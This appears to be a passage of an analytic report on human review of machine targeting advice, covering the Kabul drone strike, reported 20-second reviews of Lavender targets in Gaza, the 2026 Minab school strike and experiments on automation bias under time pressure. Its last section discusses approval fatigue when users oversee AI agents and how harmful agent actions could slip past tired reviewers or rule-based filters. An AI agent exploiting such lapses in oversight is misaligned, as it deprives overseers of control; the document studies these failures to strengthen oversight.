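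### Why famous incidents cannot give an error rate

People often use Petrov's decision to argue for human oversight, and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that humans trust machines too much. Neither example shows how often reviewers succeed or fail, because people investigate and remember decisions with extraordinary outcomes, which are not a fair sample of all decisions.

Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 attacks in each of two wars. In the first war, 100 recommendations are wrong and the crews block 90 of them. In the second, ten are wrong and the crews block none. Each war has ten mistaken attacks and ten investigations, so someone who read only the investigations could not tell that the crews caught 90% of the machine's errors in the first war and none in the second.

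The Patriot figures have the same gap, because the 18% covers only launches and leaves out any recommendations the crews rejected. If crews refused to fire at several other friendly aircraft, the machine was wrong more than 18% of the time and the crews were better reviewers than the two shootdowns suggest. If they also refused to fire at real threats, the benefit of their review would be smaller. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but the missing numbers can't be calculated from them.

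Petrov's case has a similar limitation. Podvig writes that false alarms in the Soviet system happened all the time, although this one seems to have been more serious than others. Other officers presumably dismissed many of these alarms without becoming famous, and their decisions would be better evidence of how reliably people handled such warnings than Petrov's decision alone.

Even a large set of routine cases can be misleading. According to Navy records, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft or vessels 150 times in the month before the Vincennes incident. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. A crew could easily conclude that anything worth challenging was probably military. Yet more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week, and most were not counted because no ship had found them suspicious.

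Investigators also look harder for mistakes after a disaster. If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an F-14 on an attack run, the crew might have received praise for a quick defence, and investigators would have had little reason to compare the crew's altitude reports with the tapes. Many ships that never shot down an airliner could have had the same crowded circuit and unchecked reports.

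To calculate an error rate, a military would need to record every recommendation, including those that crews rejected, and later establish what each target really was. Even that would leave out threats that neither the machine nor the crew noticed. Identifying a target is especially hard after an attack has destroyed the evidence, a problem that also affects remote drone strikes. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know in advance which recommendations are wrong.

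## Remote strike decisions in Kabul, Gaza and Iran

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries believed something was about to hit them. People who direct drones or approve target lists usually work far from their targets and face no such danger. If fear of injury were the main cause of mistaken attacks, moving the decision to a safe room should prevent most of them.

Remote human oversight did not prevent an American drone strike on a family in Kabul in 2021 or an American missile strike on an Iranian school in 2026. Israeli intelligence officers have also described approving attacks in Gaza after a check lasting seconds, though they were at desks and not under threat.

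### The pressures that remain at a distance

Distance protects a drone crew as a wall protects a police officer, but waiting may still endanger other people. In the earlier formula, attacking has the lower expected harm when the chance of a real threat exceeds A/(A + M), where A is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. If a commander expects a bombing to kill 180 people and a mistaken strike to kill ten, and counts every death equally, the threshold is 10/190, or about 5%. A calm commander who accepted those figures would destroy a car that was 94% likely to be harmless. The calculation assumes that the strike would certainly stop the bombing, and the law of war requires more than a lower expected death toll. But fear for others can lower the threshold for attacking even when nobody in the room is panicking.

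Some decision-makers may mainly fear blame for letting a militant escape. The Spokane researchers thought that fear of blame made police officers slower to shoot Black suspects. In a targeting unit, the same fear could make people more willing to attack if commanders punish missed targets more than mistaken strikes.

Workload and command pressure can cause errors even when analysts are not afraid. An analyst with hundreds of files to clear may skim them, and one whose superiors count approvals has a reason to approve. Hiring more analysts would reduce the workload but not change what superiors reward.

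### Eight hours of surveillance in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed about 170 civilians and 13 US troops. American forces expected another attack within days and were looking for a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. On 29 August they watched one from the air for eight hours and fired a missile at it when it reached a family home.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine relatives. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) lists their names and ages. Seven were children, and the youngest was two.

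Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and found no violation of the law. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that 29 people were interviewed and that Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to treat new information as support for what one already believes. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Said also cited the heightened threat and called the strike "an honest mistake". The full report is secret, so outsiders cannot check how much each cause contributed.

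### Why watching for longer did not help

Surveillance helps identify a bomber only if a bomber behaves differently from an innocent person. Both drive around a city, stop at buildings and load things into a car. According to The Intercept (2021), the Americans interpreted ordinary acts, such as picking up a laptop bag, as threatening.

Suppose observers begin with a 5% suspicion that the driver is a bomber, then see ten acts that a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to perform. Their suspicion should stay at 5%. If they instead treat each act as one and a half times as likely from a bomber, their suspicion rises to about 21% after four acts and 75% after ten, so watching longer makes them more confident even though the acts are not evidence either way.

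After the long surveillance, the team also had little time to decide whether to strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes Said's emphasis on this compressed time frame. The NZ Herald reports that a child was visible in the video minutes before the strike, but Said thought this would have been easy to miss in real time. Most of the eight hours of surveillance could not have helped the team spot the child, because they had been watching a car on the road and had only just begun to watch the courtyard.

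Said found that the planners had "a genuine belief that there was an imminent threat to US forces". This fear for others probably made waiting seem dangerous. But in the police experiments, calm people made similar errors when dispatch messages gave them a false expectation. Said's public findings do not separate the effect of fear from that of expecting a white Corolla with a bomb in it.

The investigation recommended new measures against confirmation bias and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. Said suggested assigning someone on the team to challenge its conclusions. That person could have helped in Kabul by asking what an innocent driver would have done differently that day.

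Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which he called "very unique". The recent bombing and the American withdrawal were unusual, but judging who someone is from movements seen from above is common in drone strikes. *Just Security* reasonably argues that the strike raises questions about the drone programme's basic methods.

The Pentagon first defended the strike as a successful attack on a bomber, and acknowledged the mistake only after journalists investigated. According to Common Dreams, a later *New York Times* analysis of a redacted 66-page military report found that officials had known the strike probably killed civilians. Without the journalists' work, an audit of drone strikes might have counted this false alarm as a hit.

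### Reported review times in Gaza

Unlike the team in Kabul, which was following one suspect, Israeli targeting staff had long lists of them. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used several AI systems to help choose what to bomb in Gaza. The best known are Habsora ("the Gospel"), which suggests buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants. A person had to approve each attack, so there was formally a human in the loop.

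Most public information about this review comes from two investigations by the magazines *+972* and *Local Call*. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) uses them to examine how machine speed affects the people who approve attacks. The evidence varies by claim.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day | Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, speaking publicly about the fighting in 2021 |
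| An officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, to check that the target was male | An anonymous source |
| Staff worked as if in a factory, with no time to examine a target in depth | An anonymous source |
| Superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced | An anonymous source |
| About 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong | Anonymous sources |
| Analysts must independently check that each target is lawful | The Israeli military |

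Amoroso and colleagues attribute the first figure to undisclosed sources, although Kochavi had given it on the record. They also call the 10% error rate "known", but it depends on the same kind of testimony as the 20-second figure.

The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack.

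The military's statement and the officer's account could both be partly true, because a rule can require an independent check and an officer under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of their own practice, and it may not be typical of the unit or of every strike. The remark about a factory comes from the earlier investigation, which was about the Gospel, not Lavender.

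If the account is accurate, what an officer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten are women. An officer who checks only that each target is male will catch two errors and miss eight, even with ten minutes for each target. To catch the other eight, the officer would need evidence of what the men had done, preferably evidence that Lavender had not already used.

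### A deadline that commanders can change

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent time shortages from induced ones. The shortage is inherent in a nuclear warning because a missile can arrive in less than 30 minutes. In Gaza, according to the anonymous accounts, it was induced by commanders who expected people to keep up with the machine.

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of 100 targets finishes in about 33 minutes. At ten minutes each, the work would take almost 17 hours, or less than six hours for three people. An army could decide to provide that staff. Some targets would escape during the longer review because people move, but many buildings would still be there.

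More staff would not help much if their superiors still rewarded approvals. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who wrongly overrides the machine may take the blame personally, while someone who approves a bad recommendation can blame the machine. If the personal penalty is R for wrongly rejecting a target and Q for wrongly approving one, a reviewer who wants to avoid penalties should reject a target only when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds R/(R + Q). If R is nine times Q, that chance must exceed 90%, so the reviewer would approve an attack on someone who was 80% likely to be a civilian.

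This is an extreme example, and the testimony does not establish how large the penalties were. It shows how a calm, competent person could come to rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations without any perceptual bias. Amoroso and colleagues emphasize psychological causes more. They suggest that people focus on the target in front of them and neglect information they would have to look for, and that they anchor their own answers to the machine's. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them in the Israeli unit. Experiments on how people review machine recommendations provide better evidence for them.

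Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the duty to take precautions before an attack. Their legal argument depends on how reliable the testimony is, so it would be useful to know how often reviewers rejected a target and what happened when they did.

### How a school stayed on an American target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. Twenty-five senators cited reports that at least 175 people were killed, including about 120 children, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, gives at least 123 children killed. The press has also reported 268 children killed, but this figure exceeds the senators' total for all the dead and is probably wrong.

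The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had prepared the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The data were at least nine years out of date. Satellite images show that the school became separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security. It had its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds, but the agency still labelled the building a military target.

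According to press reports summarised in the senators' letter, an analyst remarked in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that had no connection to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, and the database still did not change. The error had therefore existed for years before anyone had to make a quick decision.

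There may have been a later chance to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three unnamed sources described automatic alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software. The alerts repeatedly prompted users to verify old intelligence again, and officials reportedly ignored them for "expediency". If this is right, the reviewers already had an adequate warning and needed either to act on it or to be blocked from proceeding until they did.

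The most recent account, Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), adds time pressure. This Afghan news agency's summary of a September Bloomberg report describes a push to carry out more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have been working at once and had prepared much of the list beforehand. The summary also mentions a 90% cut in the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm. The senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so at least some of the haste was induced in Amoroso's sense.

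These accounts come mostly from unnamed people describing an unpublished investigation. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, and Central Command then held on to it. The Pentagon still had not published the findings in mid-September, when a United Nations report described the failures as going beyond negligence and possibly amounting to a war crime.

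### Whether AI contributed to the Minab strike

The American campaign relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. This does not show that Maven selected the school or mistook it for a base.

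The early evidence suggested that AI was not to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former officials and people familiar with the campaign blaming the analysts who build target lists years before a possible war. Officials also told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. They may have wanted to protect a favoured programme, but the 2019 note and the old database support their account.

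Maven has a smaller and more specific role in Bloomberg's September account. According to Khaama Press's summary, staff relied too much on the system because they wrongly expected it to spot outdated data. If they skipped a check because they thought the software had done it, that is automation bias, even if the software never made a recommendation about the school.

This is hard to reconcile with the CNN report, because people who ignored alerts about old data can hardly have been misled by a lack of alerts. The two reports may describe different software, or different people at different stages. Only the full investigation could settle this, and even that might not be enough. According to Tech Policy Press, when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether they had involved AI.

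Because of Minab, some targeting experts want more automation. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The check is a good idea for a case like Minab, because the school was on Google Maps and had its own website. But it would produce another alert, and officials had reportedly ignored the earlier ones. If the new check flagged thousands of harmless discrepancies, people would soon learn to ignore it too.

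### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026).

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that day that witnesses had warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, because targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The warning is consistent with the testimony from Gaza, but speed of approval is an imperfect measure of care. A commander might reasonably approve a strike in a minute after colleagues have spent days checking the file, and several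 people reviewed the Minab site over several years without correcting it.

Months earlier, in the spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that AI offered advantages in "targeting cycles" and that the military had to stay ahead, Lee (2026) reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has confirmed that it uses AI but says that people make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The witnesses accept that a person gives the final approval but doubt that it achieves much, so Cooper's assurance does not address their concern.

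In October, after the hearing, Summers (2026) argued in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. Summers describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike on an enemy commander might, for instance, lose the support of a community whose help the army needs. Identifying the commander faster would not speed up the judgment about whether the strike is wise.

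In November, eight months after Minab, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

### What extra time would have changed

Some proposals set a minimum time for human review. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. The rule might stop a person from approving by reflex. But the Israeli officer's reported 20 seconds is four times that minimum, and the team in Kabul had been watching for eight hours.

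In a later letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That is a better standard, because a reviewer needs independent information to check the machine's answer against. Just Security notes that operators may be unable to tell how an AI system reached a recommendation. A second screen showing the same old database would not give them an independent way to check it.

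The reviewer also needs the power to stop the attack. A rough way to combine these requirements is to split h, the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer catches, into three parts:

h = i·n·r

Here i is the share of errors where contrary evidence reaches the reviewer, n is the share of that evidence the reviewer notices in time, and r is the share of the resulting objections that stop the attack. The figures below are invented.

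| Arrangement | i | n | r | Errors caught (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried reviewer with little independent evidence | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Longer deadline | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 16% |
| More independent evidence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Longer deadline and more evidence | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 64% |
| The same, but superiors dismiss more objections | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32% |

The parts affect each other. More evidence takes longer to read, so it can lower n unless the reviewer also gets more time. A reviewer can also use extra time to find evidence, which raises i. At Minab, a few minutes with an ordinary map might have revealed the school, if someone had thought it was their job to look.

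Faster machines do not automatically provide this time. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about nuclear warning, where supporters of AI hope it will detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. If the software saves two minutes but leaders need three more to check its answer, they have one minute less to decide.

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix with technology. An analyst recorded that the Minab site looked like a school, and the software reportedly issued alerts that the site needed a new check. Neither the analyst's remark nor the alerts could delay the strike, and a longer deadline would not have changed that.

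## Experiments on reviewing machine recommendations

Outsiders don't know how many of Lavender's recommendations Israeli officers rejected, or how many of those rejections were right. In an experiment, researchers can count the machine errors people catch and the correct answers they wrongly reject. They can also vary how much time people have and whether people see the machine's answer before forming their own.

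### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

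A robot then gave its own answer. It had introduced itself by saying that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It did not actually analyze the images, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials regardless of who was right. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, but never learned whether any answer was correct.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
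|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, but only in the trials where the robot disagreed, which lowered the students' overall accuracy from 72% to about 63%. The robot alone would have been right 50% of the time, so the gain from review was about +0.13 by the earlier formula. That formula compares the students' accuracy with the robot's, so the gain can be positive even when, as here, people would have done better without the machine.

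People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the robot's agreement was no evidence that they were right. A commander who hears that an analyst and a machine agree could be falsely reassured in the same way.

Participants had some reason to defer. Those who changed their answers had been about 50% confident in them, compared with about 66% for those who didn't, and the online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were. The robot disagreed with participants in 50% of trials, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from this that it was faulty. But two independent judges who are each right 72% of the time would disagree in about 40% of trials, so a rate of 50% would not make the robot look obviously faulty.

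The robot's appearance made little difference. Students changed their minds about as often for a robot in the room as for one on a screen. Online, participants changed their answers 65% of the time when a plain machine showed a different answer in a text box, compared with 68% for a talking humanoid.

People changed an answer of "civilian" less readily than an answer of "enemy". This suggests that wrong advice to attack may be less persuasive than wrong advice to hold fire, at least when nobody is in danger.

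Participants were safe and could take as long as they liked to answer, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful. None of the samples consisted of professionals, and military analysts don't train to remember symbols. Analysts might trust themselves more, or they might be used to trusting their equipment, as the Patriot crews were. The 58% and 67% are therefore poor forecasts for a targeting unit. But the experiments show that people can abandon correct answers about whom to kill without being frightened or hurried.

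### Experience with AI and identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

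People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

Participants may have had good reason to take advice and change their answers, however, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds without a time limit, barely better than guessing. The results for people who know a lot about AI are also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about it correctly. Participants changed their answers slightly more often in harder rounds, but difficulty included hidden aircraft features as well as shorter deadlines, so the increase can't be attributed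 to time pressure alone.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the test in a May 2025 follow-up, with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In rounds where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that cadets switched in about 8% of the trials in which the AI was wrong, and civilians in about 18%.

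This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but it could not adjust for every difference between West Point cadets and other young people.

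Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as a sign of distrust. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include cases where people had already given the right answer. If so, many of the trials counted as rejections were ones where people agreed with the AI.

### How deadlines affect reliance on the machine

Rieger and Manzey (2022) varied time separately from difficulty, which Horowitz and Kahn did not do. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, they had people inspect X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without a machine's advice. People made worse decisions when they had less time. Advice reduced this harm only when it came after they had made their own assessment. In most conditions, the person and the machine together did worse than the machine alone.

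Some earlier research found that hurrying people could help. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in a simulated drone task relied more on the machine when they had less time, which improved their performance if the machine was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* explains that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a very good machine, while hurried people followed it.

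The formula for gain shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, the machine erred 2% of the time, and the reviewer caught 60% of its errors but overturned 5% of its correct decisions, adding a net 37 errors per 1,000 decisions. If a deadline makes that reviewer catch only 30% of the errors but overturn only 1% of the correct decisions, the net addition falls to about four errors per 1,000. This is an improvement only because the reviewer intervenes less, and removing the reviewer would be better still. Rieger and Manzey found no overall benefit from time pressure in either of their experiments, so the effect is not dependable.

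People under time pressure may rely more on a machine without feeling that their judgment has suffered. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people assessed tissue samples with AI advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), their average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while their confidence hardly changed. A reviewer's confidence would therefore be a poor indicator of whether a deadline was affecting their decisions.

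People who can choose whether to use a machine may also use it more often as time runs short. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found this in a simulation where planners matched missiles to missions, although the planners' general strategies did not change significantly.

### Time before the advice and time after it

Time pressure may have different effects while people form their own view and while they examine the machine's answer afterwards. A total time limit combines these two periods. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied them separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. People looked at a problem, gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

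People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had more time after seeing it, and tended to keep their own first answer when they had less. The effect of how much time they had before seeing it depended on the task.

Cao and colleagues' participants already had their own answer when the advice arrived. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the problem. Time pressure increased the share of flawed recommendations they copied from 41% to 59%. A plausible explanation for both results, which may seem to conflict, is that hurried people tend to keep the first answer they have, whether it is their own or the machine's.

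The explanation is incomplete, because time pressure also seems to have slightly increased copying among people who answered first. Still, it suggests that setting a minimum review time is not enough, because the effect of a deadline may also depend on when the reviewer sees the machine's answer. If a reviewer has 20 seconds and sees the answer immediately, the deadline may make them more likely to accept it. If they spend 15 seconds forming their own view first and have five to reconsider it, the deadline may make them more likely to keep that view, which is better only if they are more likely than the machine to be right.

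### The gain from review in one experiment

Swaroop and colleagues report enough data to calculate the gain from review. In their main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens, using a different set of logical rules for each alien. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI averaged 0.70.

The earlier formula does not require separate figures for the errors caught and the correct decisions overturned if the final accuracy is known. When each answer is simply right or wrong:

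accuracy after review = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·h = (1 − e) + gain

The gain is therefore the accuracy after review minus the machine's own accuracy (1 − e). The same subtraction works for average scores, but gives the gain in points per puzzle.

| Time pressure | When the AI's advice appeared | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice copied | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | With the puzzle | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | +0.07 |
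| No | After a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | +0.09 |
| Yes | With the puzzle | 0.74 | 41 | 59% | +0.04 |
| Yes | After a first answer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% | +0.06 |

Time pressure reduced the gain by about 0.03 however the advice was presented, but did not eliminate it. People without AI advice did much worse under pressure, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.66. The advice therefore prevented most of this drop, although hurried people copied more of its mistakes.

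The gains were positive partly because every puzzle came with all the information needed to check the AI's answer, which the Patriot operators' display in 2003 did not provide. The AI was also mediocre, which made it easier to improve on. If it had scored 0.95 and reviewers had still ended up at 0.76, the gain would have been −0.19. Swaroop and colleagues describe the time pressure as fairly strong, but each puzzle's timer showed only a recommended time, and people could keep working after it ran out.

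Averages also hide large differences between reviewers. The researchers split people into two halves by how often they copied flawed advice. Under time pressure, only the half who copied less did significantly better than the AI alone. That comparison is partly circular, because copying wrong answers lowers the score. But people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted how they behaved in the next ten, so an organisation might be able to identify poor reviewers before giving them real decisions.

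In a smaller experiment with 159 people, timers appeared in alternate five-minute blocks, and people who had worked against them continued to work quickly after they disappeared. Extending deadlines alone may therefore not slow reviewers down. A reviewer who has learned to approve targets in 20 seconds might still take 20 seconds when given ten minutes.

### Designs that prompt independent thought

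Requiring people to answer first is the best-tested way to make them think before they see the machine's recommendation. Among Swaroop and colleagues' hurried participants, it significantly reduced the copying of flawed advice, but the average score rose by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. It also added 14 seconds per puzzle, enough to cut the number a person could finish in 20 minutes from about 29 to 22. An extra 14 seconds would matter little when the target is a building that an army has watched for weeks, but would make the requirement useless against a missile seconds from impact.

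The benefit of answering before seeing the AI's advice also depends on the person. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who tended to copy the AI scored about 0.55 when they saw its advice immediately and 0.70 when they had to answer first. More independent people took longer when they answered first and were no more accurate. If the system can tell which cases are hard, requiring a first answer only on those cases, and only from people who tend to copy the AI, could save time without losing much accuracy.

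Giving a first answer does not guarantee independent judgment, however. Everyone in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments gave one, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. People who are unsure of their answer need better evidence as well as a chance to answer first.

Other designs delay the advice or show it only when people ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest both for life-or-death decisions, citing research in which similar measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. The benefit may not carry over to a targeting cell, where someone who is certain that a harmless car contains a bomb may never ask for the advice.

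A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Noti and Chen, who improved predictions of reoffending by showing a recommendation only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right. Scarce advice may be more persuasive, though. Unhurried participants in the alien experiment copied flawed advice more often when they received advice on only some puzzles.

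Telling people how reliable the machine is takes almost no extra time, but its effect varies. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the advice came from a well-tested source and 4.6% when the source was still in testing. Comparable civilians changed about 12% in both cases. The descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, although the cadets' response to them looks sensible. A label improves decisions only if it is accurate, and a general statement that a system is reliable does not help the reviewer identify the particular case the system has misjudged.

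### When a person and a machine do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two would have done alone. They usually did better than people without AI, which is an easier standard to meet. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better in creative tasks such as writing.

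The most useful finding for oversight is that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two. If the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse. For instance, people classified bird photographs correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%, which is 17 percentage points above the AI alone. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and an AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%, 4 points below the AI alone.

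A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising the machine's mistakes. But this is only a tendency. Swaroop and colleagues' participants did worse than the AI when working alone and still improved on it, perhaps because checking a proposed answer to a logic puzzle is easier than finding one.

The meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems in it are now obsolete. The experiments favoured review on tasks where an unaided person was more accurate than the AI, and there will be fewer such tasks as AI improves. A reviewer may still help by having information the machine lacks, as Petrov did in 1983.

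### Military cadets and officers with four seconds

Few experiments have combined a deadline, machine advice and military participants. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without an AI recommendation. Some cases were clear, while others required them to weigh a military advantage against harm to civilians.

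Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the moral dilemmas. The researchers report no significant effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates. They had expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but attack rates are a poor test of that, because following bad advice to attack raises the rate, following bad advice to hold fire lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out. To test their expectation, the researchers would have needed to report how often participants followed bad recommendations.

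On a scale from −100 to 100, people felt about 6 points less responsible for their decisions with the AI, and about 2 points less responsible with the shorter deadline. Both changes are small, and nobody knows whether they would make an officer less careful. Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft that did measure how well people detected errors. People assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's mistakes when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

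Military decision-makers may resist a machine's moral advice more than its claims about what is in a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Such comments don't show how participants would respond to a label that identifies a building as an enemy base. Someone who rejects a computer's moral advice can still accept a false label that leads to an unlawful attack.

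### Approving an AI agent's actions again and again

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, but real reviewers may approve recommendations every day for months. Users of AI agents are in a similar position. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and running software, and it may ask permission before deleting a file or sending data. The user is then the human in the loop, and often has to review a long series of mostly harmless requests.

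In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They cite research on experienced programmers who took shortcuts when supervising agents, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They also argue that prolonged use of automation can weaken the skills people need to notice its mistakes.

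Their paper argues for a position and does not report an experiment. The evidence it cites makes approval fatigue plausible but does not show how many harmful actions a tired user lets through. A high approval rate would not show this either, because a user who approves 99% of an agent's requests may be careless or may have a very good agent. An organisation could find out by occasionally inserting harmful requests that other software would block, and recording how often the user rejects them.

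Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and slowing them down at important points. Reducing the number of requests may help too. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each proper check takes 30 seconds, the checks take an hour and 40 minutes. If software can safely settle 180 of those requests by fixed rules, the user could spend five minutes on each of the other 20 in the same total time. But the user will never see any harmful action that the rules classify as safe.

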